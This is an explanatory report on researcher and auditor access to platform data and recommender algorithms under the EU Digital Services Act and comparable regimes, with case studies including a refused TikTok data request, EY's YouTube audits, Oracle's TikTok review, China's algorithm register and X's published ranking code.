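Suppose a Dutch psychologist wants to know whether "dispersion", TikTok's measure to limit runs of similar videos, reduces how many weight-loss videos teenagers see.

A researcher studying TikTok would start with its data catalogue. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) requires every very large platform to publish a description of the data researchers can request. The catalogue should include data on the risks the company has identified and its measures against them, so it should cover dispersion. It doesn't have to be complete, and researchers may request data it leaves out. In notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) recorded that the catalogues were still "underdeveloped and highly superficial".

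The psychologist then applies through the Commission's online portal. She needs a separate application for each platform, so comparing TikTok with YouTube would take two. She can apply to the Dutch coordinator or to the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. For TikTok and most other very large platforms, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. It encourages researchers in the EU to apply to their home coordinator first. That coordinator makes an initial assessment, but the Irish regulator decides.

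The text of the law in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* sets seven conditions for applicants:

1. They belong to a research organisation.
2. They are independent of commercial interests.
3. They disclose who funds the research.
4. They can keep the data secure and confidential, and protect personal data.
5. The data and the time frames they request are necessary for the research and proportionate to its purpose.
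6. They will use the data to study systemic risks in the EU, or the measures that platforms take against those risks.
7. They will publish the results free of charge within a reasonable time.

The first condition excludes most journalists. Campaign groups may qualify if they do scientific research in support of a public-interest mission, according to *Article 40 DSA*, Coimisiún na Meán's answers for applicants. The document also states that disclosing a commercial interest is not enough to meet the second condition.

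### The order and the platform's objections

If the coordinator approves the application, it sends the platform a legal order called a "reasoned request". The request specifies which data the platform must provide, how it must provide them, and the start and end dates for access. The coordinator also publishes a summary on the portal.

The platform can ask for changes to the request on the grounds that it doesn't have the data, or that giving access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets. Either way, it must propose an alternative that would still serve the purpose of the request. If TikTok considered its limits on repetition a trade secret, it might offer the psychologist daily counts of the weight-loss videos each teenager saw. Under the European Commission's delegated act, commercial considerations may justify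 stricter conditions of access but not an automatic refusal.

A platform that still disagrees can ask for mediation at its own expense. The coordinator doesn't have to take part, and its last decision stands if mediation fails.

| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Coordinator decides on the application | 80 working days, with extensions in justified cases |
| Platform asks for changes | 15 days |
| Coordinator decides on the changes | 15 days |
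| Platform asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Both sides agree on a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation | 40 working days |

In *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2025) calculate that the time limits add up to 175 working days, or close to nine months. They argue that the limits help researchers plan and stop platforms from delaying indefinitely. But the process can take longer, because the coordinator can extend the first stage and the platform can go to court at any time.

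The coordinator also decides how researchers will access the data. It can have the platform send them files, or require them to work in a secure processing environment, a computer system where they can analyse records but not take copies away. The operator must give each researcher a personal login, log what they do and provide enough computing power. The platform may run the system itself, as TikTok does with the environment it offers to non-profit groups. But the platform can't restrict standard analytical tools, or make researchers refresh or delete data, unless the reasoned request includes that condition. TikTok's rule that users of its Research API must refresh their data every 30 days would therefore not apply automatically.

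### What researchers can ask for

The delegated act gives examples of data that researchers can request:

- users' profiles and networks, and histories of what individual users saw and how they responded
- data on recommendations, including the data used to personalise them
- the results of A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a feature to different groups of users and compares the outcomes
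- archives of moderated content, and records of changes to moderation systems.

These would fill many of the gaps outside researchers have faced. With an archive of removed videos, for example, they could check how often a hate-speech filter was wrong. However, the list is in a recital, an introductory passage that helps people interpret the law but does not itself create a duty. *Puppets or partners?* (2026), a paper on coordinated political messaging, objects that the act never settles which categories of data platforms must provide, and calls for a compulsory minimum. The Irish regulator says researchers may request any type of data if they meet the seven conditions. That is generous in principle, but each applicant has to argue the case from the beginning.

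The psychologist could ask for the results of experiments that TikTok has already run. The most useful data would be the viewing histories of teenagers in the control group that reportedly did not receive TikTok's measures against harmful repetition, along with those of teenagers outside that group.

It is less clear whether a researcher could make TikTok run a new experiment. Article 40(4) covers access to data, and TikTok could reply that it has no data from a test that never took place. The delegated act gives non-existent data as an example of a justified objection. Seiling and colleagues see a possible opening in a passage that allows "other access modalities" besides file transfers and secure environments. They suggest these could include testbeds, where researchers experiment with simulated or real data, and linking platform records to surveys of consenting users. Linking surveys looks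 easier to justify because it adds to existing records without changing anyone's feed. No approved request has yet tested either approach.

### A refused request about Romania

One of the first applications concerned paid political content on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi describe how their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar, from two Dutch universities, applied through the Dutch coordinator on the day the portal opened.

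The team wanted to measure the risks from influencer marketing and political livestreams, find out how openly people disclosed payments, and study how TikTok and its users applied the platform's rules. It asked for public posts that were hard to get because of faults in TikTok's API. It also asked for non-public data, including content users had reported, records of videos reshared outside TikTok, and internal enforcement guidelines.

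Coimisiún na Meán refused the application on 19 February 2026. It found that the team had not:

- proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers
- said enough about their independence from commercial interests
- shown that they could meet the security and confidentiality requirements
- justified the data and time frames they had requested
- explained which results they would publish, given the need to protect personal data.

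The first failure was in the paperwork. The researchers worked full time at their universities, but their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* states that the regulator assesses only documents in English or Irish. Applicants can easily overlook this rule when they apply through a coordinator in another country. The security and data failures were more substantial because the team had requested sensitive records from an election.

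The list of failures does not include funding or the purpose of the research. The regulator therefore seems to have accepted that paid political content in an election can be a systemic risk, and to have objected mainly to how the team documented its plans.

Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that Article 40 is an administrative procedure with "an incredibly high burden of proof". They had followed the standards that had won them research grants, where the reviewers are mostly other academics. Under Article 40, a public authority decides, and its decision can be challenged in court. They had also expected Dutch administrative law to apply, but learned that Irish law governed the procedure and that the Dutch assessment was a non-binding opinion.

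They advise researchers to treat an application as coming from the whole university, and to involve its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Two universities working together may also need a contract specifying who is liable if data leaks. Few researchers have ready access to all these people, so the burden will be heaviest at small institutions.

The Irish regulator's guidance for applicants came out around the time of the refusal, too late for the team to use in its application. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported it a day later. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept that they applied too soon, though partly to test the procedure. Their account covers a single case from the applicants' side, so it can't show how strict the regulator is in general.

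Approval might not have settled the larger argument about the election. The data the team describes could have shown who was paid to promote candidates and how TikTok handled complaints, but not whether the recommender itself favoured Călin Georgescu.

### Forty-nine applications and no approvals

Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports a Commission official's statement that no researcher had yet obtained access but that national regulators were getting closer to granting it after a difficult start.

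Four months later, on 16 September, Bruns noted from Weller's talk that coordinators had still not approved any applications. About 80 working days had passed since the May count, so they should have decided all 49 applications or given reasons for a delay. Weller said that coordinators reviewed applications very closely and went through several rounds of questions with researchers before considering approval. Careful questions may be better for applicants than quick refusals, but they also make everyone wait longer to find out how platforms will respond to an order.

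Platforms may respond with lawsuits. The Irish law firm Matheson points out in its briefing *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* that a platform which thinks a researcher is entitled to no data may have to appeal as soon as it receives the reasoned request, because the deadlines are tight. Matheson expects case law to develop quickly. But there had been no approvals by mid-September, so platforms had no reasoned request to challenge, and no court had decided how far trade-secret protection reaches.

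### The limits of "systemic risk"

Researchers can use the procedure only to study systemic risks in the EU and the measures against them. The DSA lists four broad categories of these risks, but *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that the law gives no single definition of systemic risk. A study of self-harm videos or election manipulation fits the list easily. A study of demonetisation on YouTube would probably have to focus on a fundamental right, such as freedom from discrimination, because lost income alone is not on the list.

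A vague term gives platforms something to dispute, but it also leaves room for harms that lawmakers did not foresee. Seiling and colleagues argue that researchers and coordinators will help define the term through the requests they make and approve. The geographical limit is firmer. Researchers from outside the EU can apply, but only to study risks within it. An American team could use the procedure to study whether TikTok's feed treated parties unequally in an EU election, but not the partisan gap that researchers using sock puppets found in American feeds.

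The fifth condition, that the data must be necessary and proportionate, causes a more practical problem. Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues point out in *The Great Data Standoff* that platforms demand precise requests, but researchers have to write them without knowing what data a platform holds. A broad request may fail as disproportionate, and a narrow one may leave out the data they need. The psychologist, for example, could ask for viewing histories without knowing whether TikTok also keeps a score for how repetitive each feed is. Better data catalogues would help, as would published summaries of earlier requests once they exist.

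### Money and the Irish bottleneck

Researchers often need to show they have data before they can win a grant, but without a grant they may not have the time or legal help to apply for the data. *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* calls this a vicious cycle and notes there was no dedicated funding to break it.

The delegated act solves part of the problem by letting applicants, who must disclose their funding, list a grant application that is still under evaluation. A funder could therefore offer money on condition that the coordinator approves the request, and the coordinator could assess the request before the money arrives. Somebody would still have to pay for the months of preparation. A small grant for writing applications, or a legal and security service shared by several universities, would help most with that stage. GESIS has begun to advise applicants.

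The Irish regulator is another bottleneck because it decides most applications for the whole EU. Coordinators in researchers' home countries can reduce its workload by checking documents and making the first assessment, and they are trying to harmonise their methods. But the Irish regulator must still make its own full assessment, and the Romanian case shows that applying at home does not guarantee that Ireland will accept the documents. Having one regulator could also help researchers, who would know what to expect if its decisions were consistent. Seiling and colleagues want national governments to give coordinators enough money and protect their independence.

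### Privacy and checking the results

While the rules were being drafted, platforms argued that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers would handle them carelessly. Weller observed that the same companies regularly sell data. That weakens their case, but viewing histories are still sensitive, and the people in the records need not have agreed to take part, because the delegated act requires coordinators to check for a legal basis such as public interest rather than for users' consent.

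The vetted-researcher procedure does not depend on users' consent. This is its main ethical difference from data donation and also its main scientific advantage, because the records can include people who would never have volunteered. Safeguards therefore have to provide the protection that consent provides elsewhere. A secure environment is a good safeguard because researchers can calculate how many teenagers saw 30 weight-loss videos in a day without taking away any teenager's history.

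The delegated act also addresses the complaint that platforms cannot share personal data without breaking the GDPR. It states that a reasoned request creates a legal obligation to provide the data, which is a lawful ground for sharing it under the GDPR. Researchers must separately show that their own use is lawful, and may need to formally assess the risks to users.

Strict privacy protections make the findings harder to check. Vetted researchers may not share the data with journal reviewers or with colleagues outside the approved team, and they must apply again to use the same data for another project. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that highly sensitive studies may require new forms of peer review and publication.

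A second team could use the published summary to apply for the same records and run the first team's code on them. But it might wait another four months for a decision, and the platform might have deleted some of the records by then. A coordinator could make the results easier to check by keeping the data in a secure environment for a fixed time after publication and approving a reviewer as part of the original team. The Irish regulator's rules don't limit how many researchers an application can include, though each must meet the conditions.

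Researchers also need a way to check whether the platform has given them complete data. An earlier draft of the delegated act required a summary of the whole research project, and critics feared that a platform could use the summary to tamper with the records. The final version requires applicants to reveal less. Researchers could also compare the records with histories donated by some of the same users, with those users' permission. If the two disagreed, the researchers could ask the coordinator for an explanation.

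### The United Kingdom and the United States

Britain has passed a law allowing a similar system but is still discussing how to create it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to make regulations requiring online services to give information to researchers studying online safety. Researchers gain no access until those regulations exist, and ministers would have to decide which researchers qualify, what data they can request and who judges the requests.

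An expert taskforce set up by Smart Data Research UK, a public research programme, published its final report in September 2026 to inform ongoing policy discussions. The taskforce concluded that researchers still faced significant barriers and outlined steps towards a more secure framework for access, according to *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026).

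*Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) argues that the need is urgent because governments are pressing platforms to adopt protections for teenagers, such as default time limits, and someone independent needs to find out whether they work. British researchers can already apply for data under the DSA, but only to study risks in the EU, so they could learn how a time limit affected Irish teenagers before they could learn how it affected British ones.

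The American proposal is further from taking effect. The 2023 version of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Besides its legal protection for researchers, the bill would have required platforms to give data to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had approved. Review by a government research funder would have been closer to the grant process that Goanta and Iamnitchi knew. The Federal Trade Commission would have enforced the platforms' duty to provide data.

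## Inspection by hired auditors, regulators and partners

Accountants have been reading YouTube's code since 2024, while academics have waited for internal data under the DSA. The European Commission and China's internet regulator can demand information from the platforms they supervise, and the American software company Oracle reviews TikTok's code in the United States. All of these inspectors can see information that outside researchers can't, but they publish only part of what they learn.

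| Arrangement | Who inspects | Who chooses the inspector | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory audit under the DSA | An accounting or consulting firm | The platform, which also pays | A long report with confidential parts removed |
| European Commission investigation | Commission staff and experts they appoint | The Commission | Summaries of findings, and sometimes a decision |
| TikTok's American joint venture | Oracle | The parties to the deal, including Oracle | What the venture decides to publish |
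| China's algorithm register | The internet regulator | The state | A short description of each algorithm |

### Who hires the auditors

Article 37 of the DSA requires very large online platforms to commission and pay for an audit each year. Google hired EY to audit YouTube in 2024 and 2025. KPMG carried out TikTok's first audit. An auditor may not sell the platform related non-audit services in the year before or after the audit, audit it under Article 37 for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result.

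The auditor may still have other business with its client. EY's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) discloses that the firm provides audit, tax and advisory services to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and buys advertising from Google. EY concluded that the advertising purchases did not affect its independence because it made them as an ordinary customer on market terms.

A platform can also replace an auditor whose report it dislikes. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out most of the early audits. X hired a different firm, FTI Consulting, whose relatively critical first report gave X negative opinions on risk assessment and other matters that the Commission was already investigating. X chose another auditor for the next round. It may have had other reasons, but its decision shows other auditors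 that they could lose a client by writing a critical report.

DSA auditors have to reach "reasonable assurance", which means doing enough work to make a wrong conclusion acceptably unlikely. This is a higher standard than the "limited assurance" that accountants give after a lighter review. For each obligation, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative, or explains why it could not reach one. A single negative opinion makes the overall opinion negative.

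The overall opinion is therefore not very informative. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) records that all five of its audited services received a negative overall opinion in 2025, although EY found that they had met 331 of 352 obligations, or 94 per cent. Google objects that the rule gives a misleading picture, but the percentage can mislead too, because it weights every obligation equally. The duty to give authorities a point of contact counts as three obligations, while the duty to offer recommendations without profiling counts as one.

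### One recommender obligation, from test to opinion

EY's 2024 audit, which covered 28 August 2023 to 31 May 2024, tested YouTube's compliance with Article 38, the duty to offer recommendations without profiling, as follows:

1. Google's management asserted in writing that YouTube complied. The audit examined that assertion.
2. EY set a pass mark. YouTube would fail if the relevant control did not work for at least 95 per cent of the period, or if more than 5 per cent of cases were wrong.
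3. Google's staff showed the auditors how users could switch off profiling, mainly by turning off or deleting their watch and search history.
4. The auditors read the code and concluded that it let users do this.
5. They looked at screenshots from Google, repeated the steps themselves, and compared YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the settings.
6. They checked the recommender's documentation, its performance dashboards and the controls on who could change it. They also asked management whether anything significant had changed since the demonstration.
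7. They gave a positive opinion.

Reading the code and comparing the results is a good combination, and few outsiders could read the code. But EY did not publish how many accounts it used, which countries it tested in, or how the recommendations changed, so another auditor could not repeat the comparison from its description. A more informative test would give two accounts very different viewing histories, switch off profiling on both, and measure how similar their recommendations became. Outside researchers could do that with sock puppet accounts.

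EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, complained in March that YouTube made the option without profiling "counter-intuitive and difficult to access". EY's auditors had earlier followed the steps and found the controls directly and easily accessible under Article 27(3). YouTube's interface may have changed in between, and the auditors knew what they were looking for. A better test of whether the setting is easy to find would be to ask 100 ordinary users to look for it and report how many succeed within two minutes.

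Google blacked out very little of EY's published report. It hid the names of the person responsible at EY and of Google's contact, and some details of communication with regulators, but nothing in the parts on Articles 27 and 38. The screenshots, the code and the two sets of recommendations are missing because EY described its evidence without including it.

### What the auditors concluded about YouTube

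EY also gave positive opinions in 2024 on YouTube's explanation of its recommender. It listed the main parameters YouTube discloses, including watch history, searches, subscriptions, watch time, likes, "Not interested" clicks and survey answers, and judged them reasonable. But EY stated that it gave no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". A positive opinion on Article 27 therefore means only that YouTube described its recommender adequately, and doesn't cover whether the recommender treats users well.

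Google supplied many of the definitions that EY used. The professional standards for this work forbid auditors to develop their own criteria, so they can only accept the client's definitions, suggest improvements or find them insufficient. For example, the DSA forbids "undue delay" in giving researchers access to public data, and Google defined this as usually taking more than 15 to 30 days. EY checked a sample of applications against that limit, found that Google had met it and gave a positive opinion. It did not report testing whether YouTube's search returned all the relevant videos. Rieder and colleagues began to document videos missing from that search in April 2024, before the audit period ended.

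Small samples can also miss faults. EY checked at least 25 cases from a large set, and when it had less other evidence, it either checked more, such as 60, or did further tests. If 5 per cent of cases were wrong, a random sample of 25 would contain no errors 28 per cent of the time, and a sample of 60 about 5 per cent of the time.

The audit is weakest on systemic risk. EY gave YouTube's risk assessment a positive opinion with comments, and recommended that Google record enough information for an auditor to repeat its risk ratings. EY repeated the recommendation the following year, and Google said it had dealt with the problem by 28 August 2025. EY also gave a positive opinion in 2024 on Article 35, which requires effective measures against the risks. Google had not finished checking any of the new measures by the end of the audit period, so EY could assess only whether Google had a suitable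 process for choosing them.

DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) found similar weaknesses across the first round of audits, including gaps in what auditors covered and a reluctance to interpret the law. According to the paper, auditors had particular trouble assessing the risks from recommenders. It also found some useful disclosures in the audit reports, including the platforms' own definitions of compliance. Without the audit, for example, researchers might not have known what Google meant by "undue delay."

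In its 2025 audit of YouTube, EY tested ten notices from trusted flaggers, organisations that national authorities recognise as skilled at reporting illegal content. YouTube had not given three of them priority and a prompt decision. It was also late in handling two trusted-flagger notices about illegal hate speech under the EU's hate-speech code, which the audit covered for the first time. Google said it had improved the process in March 2025, but EY did not test the new version. YouTube had also failed to publish 24 of its 33 sets of terms in all the EU's official languages.

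These findings about procedure are useful, but they don't show how often YouTube's filters wrongly removed a video or missed hate speech. EY also recommended that YouTube break down its moderation reporting by official language where the Commission's new template required it, but YouTube's first report in that format was still organized by country.

Google's response listed no audit recommendations for YouTube on recommender transparency, the option without profiling, or researchers' access to public data. Other platforms' audits followed a similar pattern. KPMG (2025), itself a DSA auditor, found that content moderation received the most negative opinions that year, especially for the handling of complaints and trusted flaggers. By contrast, the information requests it analysed most often concerned systemic risk, followed by recommenders. An auditor can easily tell whether a company answered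 a notice late, but deciding whether a recommender harms teenagers requires research and a judgement about what counts as harm.

Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that platforms had not published all of the 2026 documents by 1 December. Those available included another critical report by FTI, which again found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors, for the second year in a row, and rejected its reasons for refusing site-wide age checks. Auditors can therefore contradict a paying client. But Scott and Jahangir caution that the documents do not address whether companies are keeping users safe. Their searchable library of the reports should make it easier to see whether auditors apply the same standard to different platforms.

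Platforms have more choice about inspections that fall outside Article 37. One measure in the EU's disinformation code gives outside auditors access to services and data so they can check companies' figures on disinformation and advertising money, but TikTok did not sign up to that measure.

### What the Commission can demand

Article 69 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets European Commission inspectors enter a company's premises, examine records and question staff. They can bring outside experts and require the company to explain its algorithms and data handling. Under Article 72, the Commission can also order access to a platform's databases and algorithms to monitor compliance. It can fine a company up to 1 per cent of its annual turnover for giving false information or refusing an inspection.

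The European Commission also has less intrusive options. In October 2024 it asked YouTube for information about the parameters its recommender uses and their role in spreading harmful content. In January 2025 it asked X for internal documents on its recommender and recent changes to it, ordered the company to preserve further documents, and demanded access to some of its commercial APIs. X had published recommender code almost two years earlier, but investigators still needed to know how the current system worked and how it had changed.

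The Commission gets technical help from the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which opened in Seville in 2023 and belongs to the Commission's research service. Its data and social scientists help investigators test platforms and interpret what companies send them. The centre also studies the long-term effects of algorithms, so it can address questions that a yearly compliance audit leaves out.

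An investigator with these powers could demand the results from the control group that reportedly did not get TikTok's measures against repetition, without first telling the company which result looked suspicious.

But the law protects business secrets, and most of this evidence stays unpublished, as in the case about TikTok's feed. The Commission investigates, decides and sets the fine itself, so a short summary will not reassure a company or politician who distrusts the Commission. Courts can review its decisions only after the investigation ends, which may take years.

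### Oracle and TikTok's American recommender

In January 2026 TikTok transferred control of user data, the recommender and moderation in America to a new joint venture. Oracle and two investment firms, Silver Lake and MGX, each own 15 per cent, and ByteDance keeps 19.9 per cent. An American law had required ByteDance to give up control of the app or see it banned, because lawmakers feared that China's government could obtain Americans' data or influence what users saw.

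The venture promised to retrain, test and update the recommender on American users' data and to keep it in Oracle's cloud. As the "trusted security partner", Oracle reviews the source code and checks that the venture follows national security terms agreed with the government. The venture also promised transparency reports and outside certification of its security. Public descriptions of the deal don't specify who receives Oracle's findings, though the government presumably does.

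Oracle has the technical skill to look for things a sock-puppet audit would miss, such as a hidden connection sending data to China. But it is a part-owner and supplies the computing, so its review is not an independent audit. The code is also slow to review. In 2024 the US Justice Department told a court that TikTok had about 2 billion lines of code and that Oracle had estimated it would need three years to review them.

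Retraining the model on American data may also change less than it seems. If the partisan gap that Ibrahim and colleagues measured in 2024 came from viewers' own habits, a new model trained on those habits would reproduce it. The gap could remain even if security reviewers found no foreign interference.

Outsiders could repeat that 2024 test, but if the results differed, they couldn't tell whether retraining, new owners, new moderation rules or a different news cycle was the cause. Within days of the takeover, some users complained that TikTok was suppressing videos critical of President Trump, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre. Users could have tested that explanation with dated server logs and a record of moderation decisions, but they didn't have them.

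### China's register and Douyin's explanation

China has required some platforms to register their recommendation algorithms since March 2022. The rule covers services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, including Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese counterpart to TikTok. Within ten working days of launching such a service, a company must tell the Cyberspace Administration of China what type of algorithm it uses and where, and submit its own assessment of the algorithm's safety.

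The regulator published its first list of 30 registered algorithms in August 2022. The public entries describe each algorithm's purpose and basic operation in a few sentences, and the self-assessments remain private. Anyone can learn that Douyin uses users' behaviour to recommend videos, but not how it weighs a like against a comment. The same rules require platforms to let users switch off personalised recommendations, much as Article 38 does in the EU. They also require platforms to promote "mainstream values", so the register helps the state control what people see as well as protect them from companies.

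Douyin went further in 2025 by opening a website that explains its recommender, after the government began a campaign against problems such as "information cocoons" (feeds that keep showing people the same kind of material). The published formula, which multiplies the predicted probability of each action by a value, is essentially the one in TikTok's leaked document.

The resemblance makes the leak more credible as a description of ByteDance's general approach, though it doesn't prove that the two apps use the same model. Neither the leak nor Douyin's explanation includes the current values or the trained model.

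### Would publishing the code be enough?

X went further in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and published much of the code that recommends posts, along with the weights in its ranking score. A predicted reply had a weight of 13.5, a predicted like 0.5, and a predicted report to moderators −369. With these weights, an outsider could work through a comparison that is impossible for YouTube or TikTok. The example below uses invented probabilities and leaves out the other actions in the formula.

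| | Post A | Post B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 10% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 3% | 13.5 |
| Chance of a report | 0% | 0.05% | −369 |
| Score | 0.185 | 0.246 | |

Post B ranks higher, although fewer people would like it and some would report it, because replies carry so much weight. The formula doesn't distinguish an angry reply from a friendly one. Critics of engagement-based ranking want to see choices like this, and here they can do so without having to infer them from sock-puppet accounts.

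The code also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Outside testers would have had trouble separating this advantage from the subscribers' own popularity. Readers of the code found labels marking whether an author was Elon Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. The company said it used these labels only to monitor results, and it removed them after the publicity. Readers could not tell from the published code whether anyone had ever used them differently.

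Even in 2023, nobody could use the release to reproduce a real user's feed. Several things were missing:

- **The trained model.** Code describes how a network calculates a probability, but the millions of numbers it learned from users determine the answer. The same code trained on different data could give Post B a 1 per cent chance of a reply instead of 3 per cent, and Post A would then rank first.
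- **The data.** The system needs each user's history and the posts available at that moment, both of which change constantly.
- **The live settings.** A company can override a default value in the code, run different versions for different users or switch on an emergency rule. A published multiplier of four is good evidence of what engineers built, but not proof of what every user received.
- **The safety systems.** Twitter held back parts of the code that dealt with abuse and manipulation, so readers couldn't fully trace why a post had lost visibility.

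In January 2026, X published a new version of its ranking code, in which a model based on Grok, the language model made by its sister company xAI, had replaced most of the hand-written rules. The code showed which user actions the model predicts and that the system adds up those predictions with weights to score a post. This time X withheld the weights, citing security, so readers could see that blocking or reporting an author lowers a post's score, but not by how much.

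The second release was less informative partly because the system had changed. An engineer can read a hand-written rule that favours paying subscribers, but not a similar preference that a model has learned from past behaviour. YouTube has made a similar change with PLUM, so publishing its code now might reveal less about particular recommendations than it would have ten years ago. The code would still show which user actions the system counts, where staff can intervene and whether certain accounts have special rules.

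Publishing live weights also helps spammers, who could organise fake arguments once they knew that replies counted 27 times as much as likes. A company could instead publish its weights after a delay, with a dated list of changes, which would help researchers interpret their tests.

### The case for inspectors who work in private

Professional inspectors can examine the model weights in use and users' viewing histories in confidence. EY had more than 100 people working on its audit, far more than most research teams could afford. Its contract with Google allowed intrusive tests of Google's systems, though both agreed to avoid testing on live services where possible. Unlike academics, the Commission can fine companies that don't comply with its requests.

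Under the same contract, Google, as EY's client, could withhold information it considered legally privileged, but it had to tell EY, which could then change its report or refuse to issue it. EY and Google could also agree to exclude obligations that fell outside EY's experience. These terms may be normal for an accounting firm, but they mean that how deeply the firm inspects a recommender depends partly on the skills it already has.

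A regulator could make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit by choosing the auditor and paying it from a fee charged to all large platforms. A company could then no longer drop a critical auditor, and the auditor would have less reason to accept definitions that suit the company. The Commission could also set a minimum test for each recommender, such as comparing two accounts with profiling switched off, and require auditors to publish the number of accounts, the method and the error rate.

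Those figures would not reveal code or personal data. Academics could run the public part of the test and compare their results with the auditor's. If the results differed sharply, the Commission would know which records to demand.
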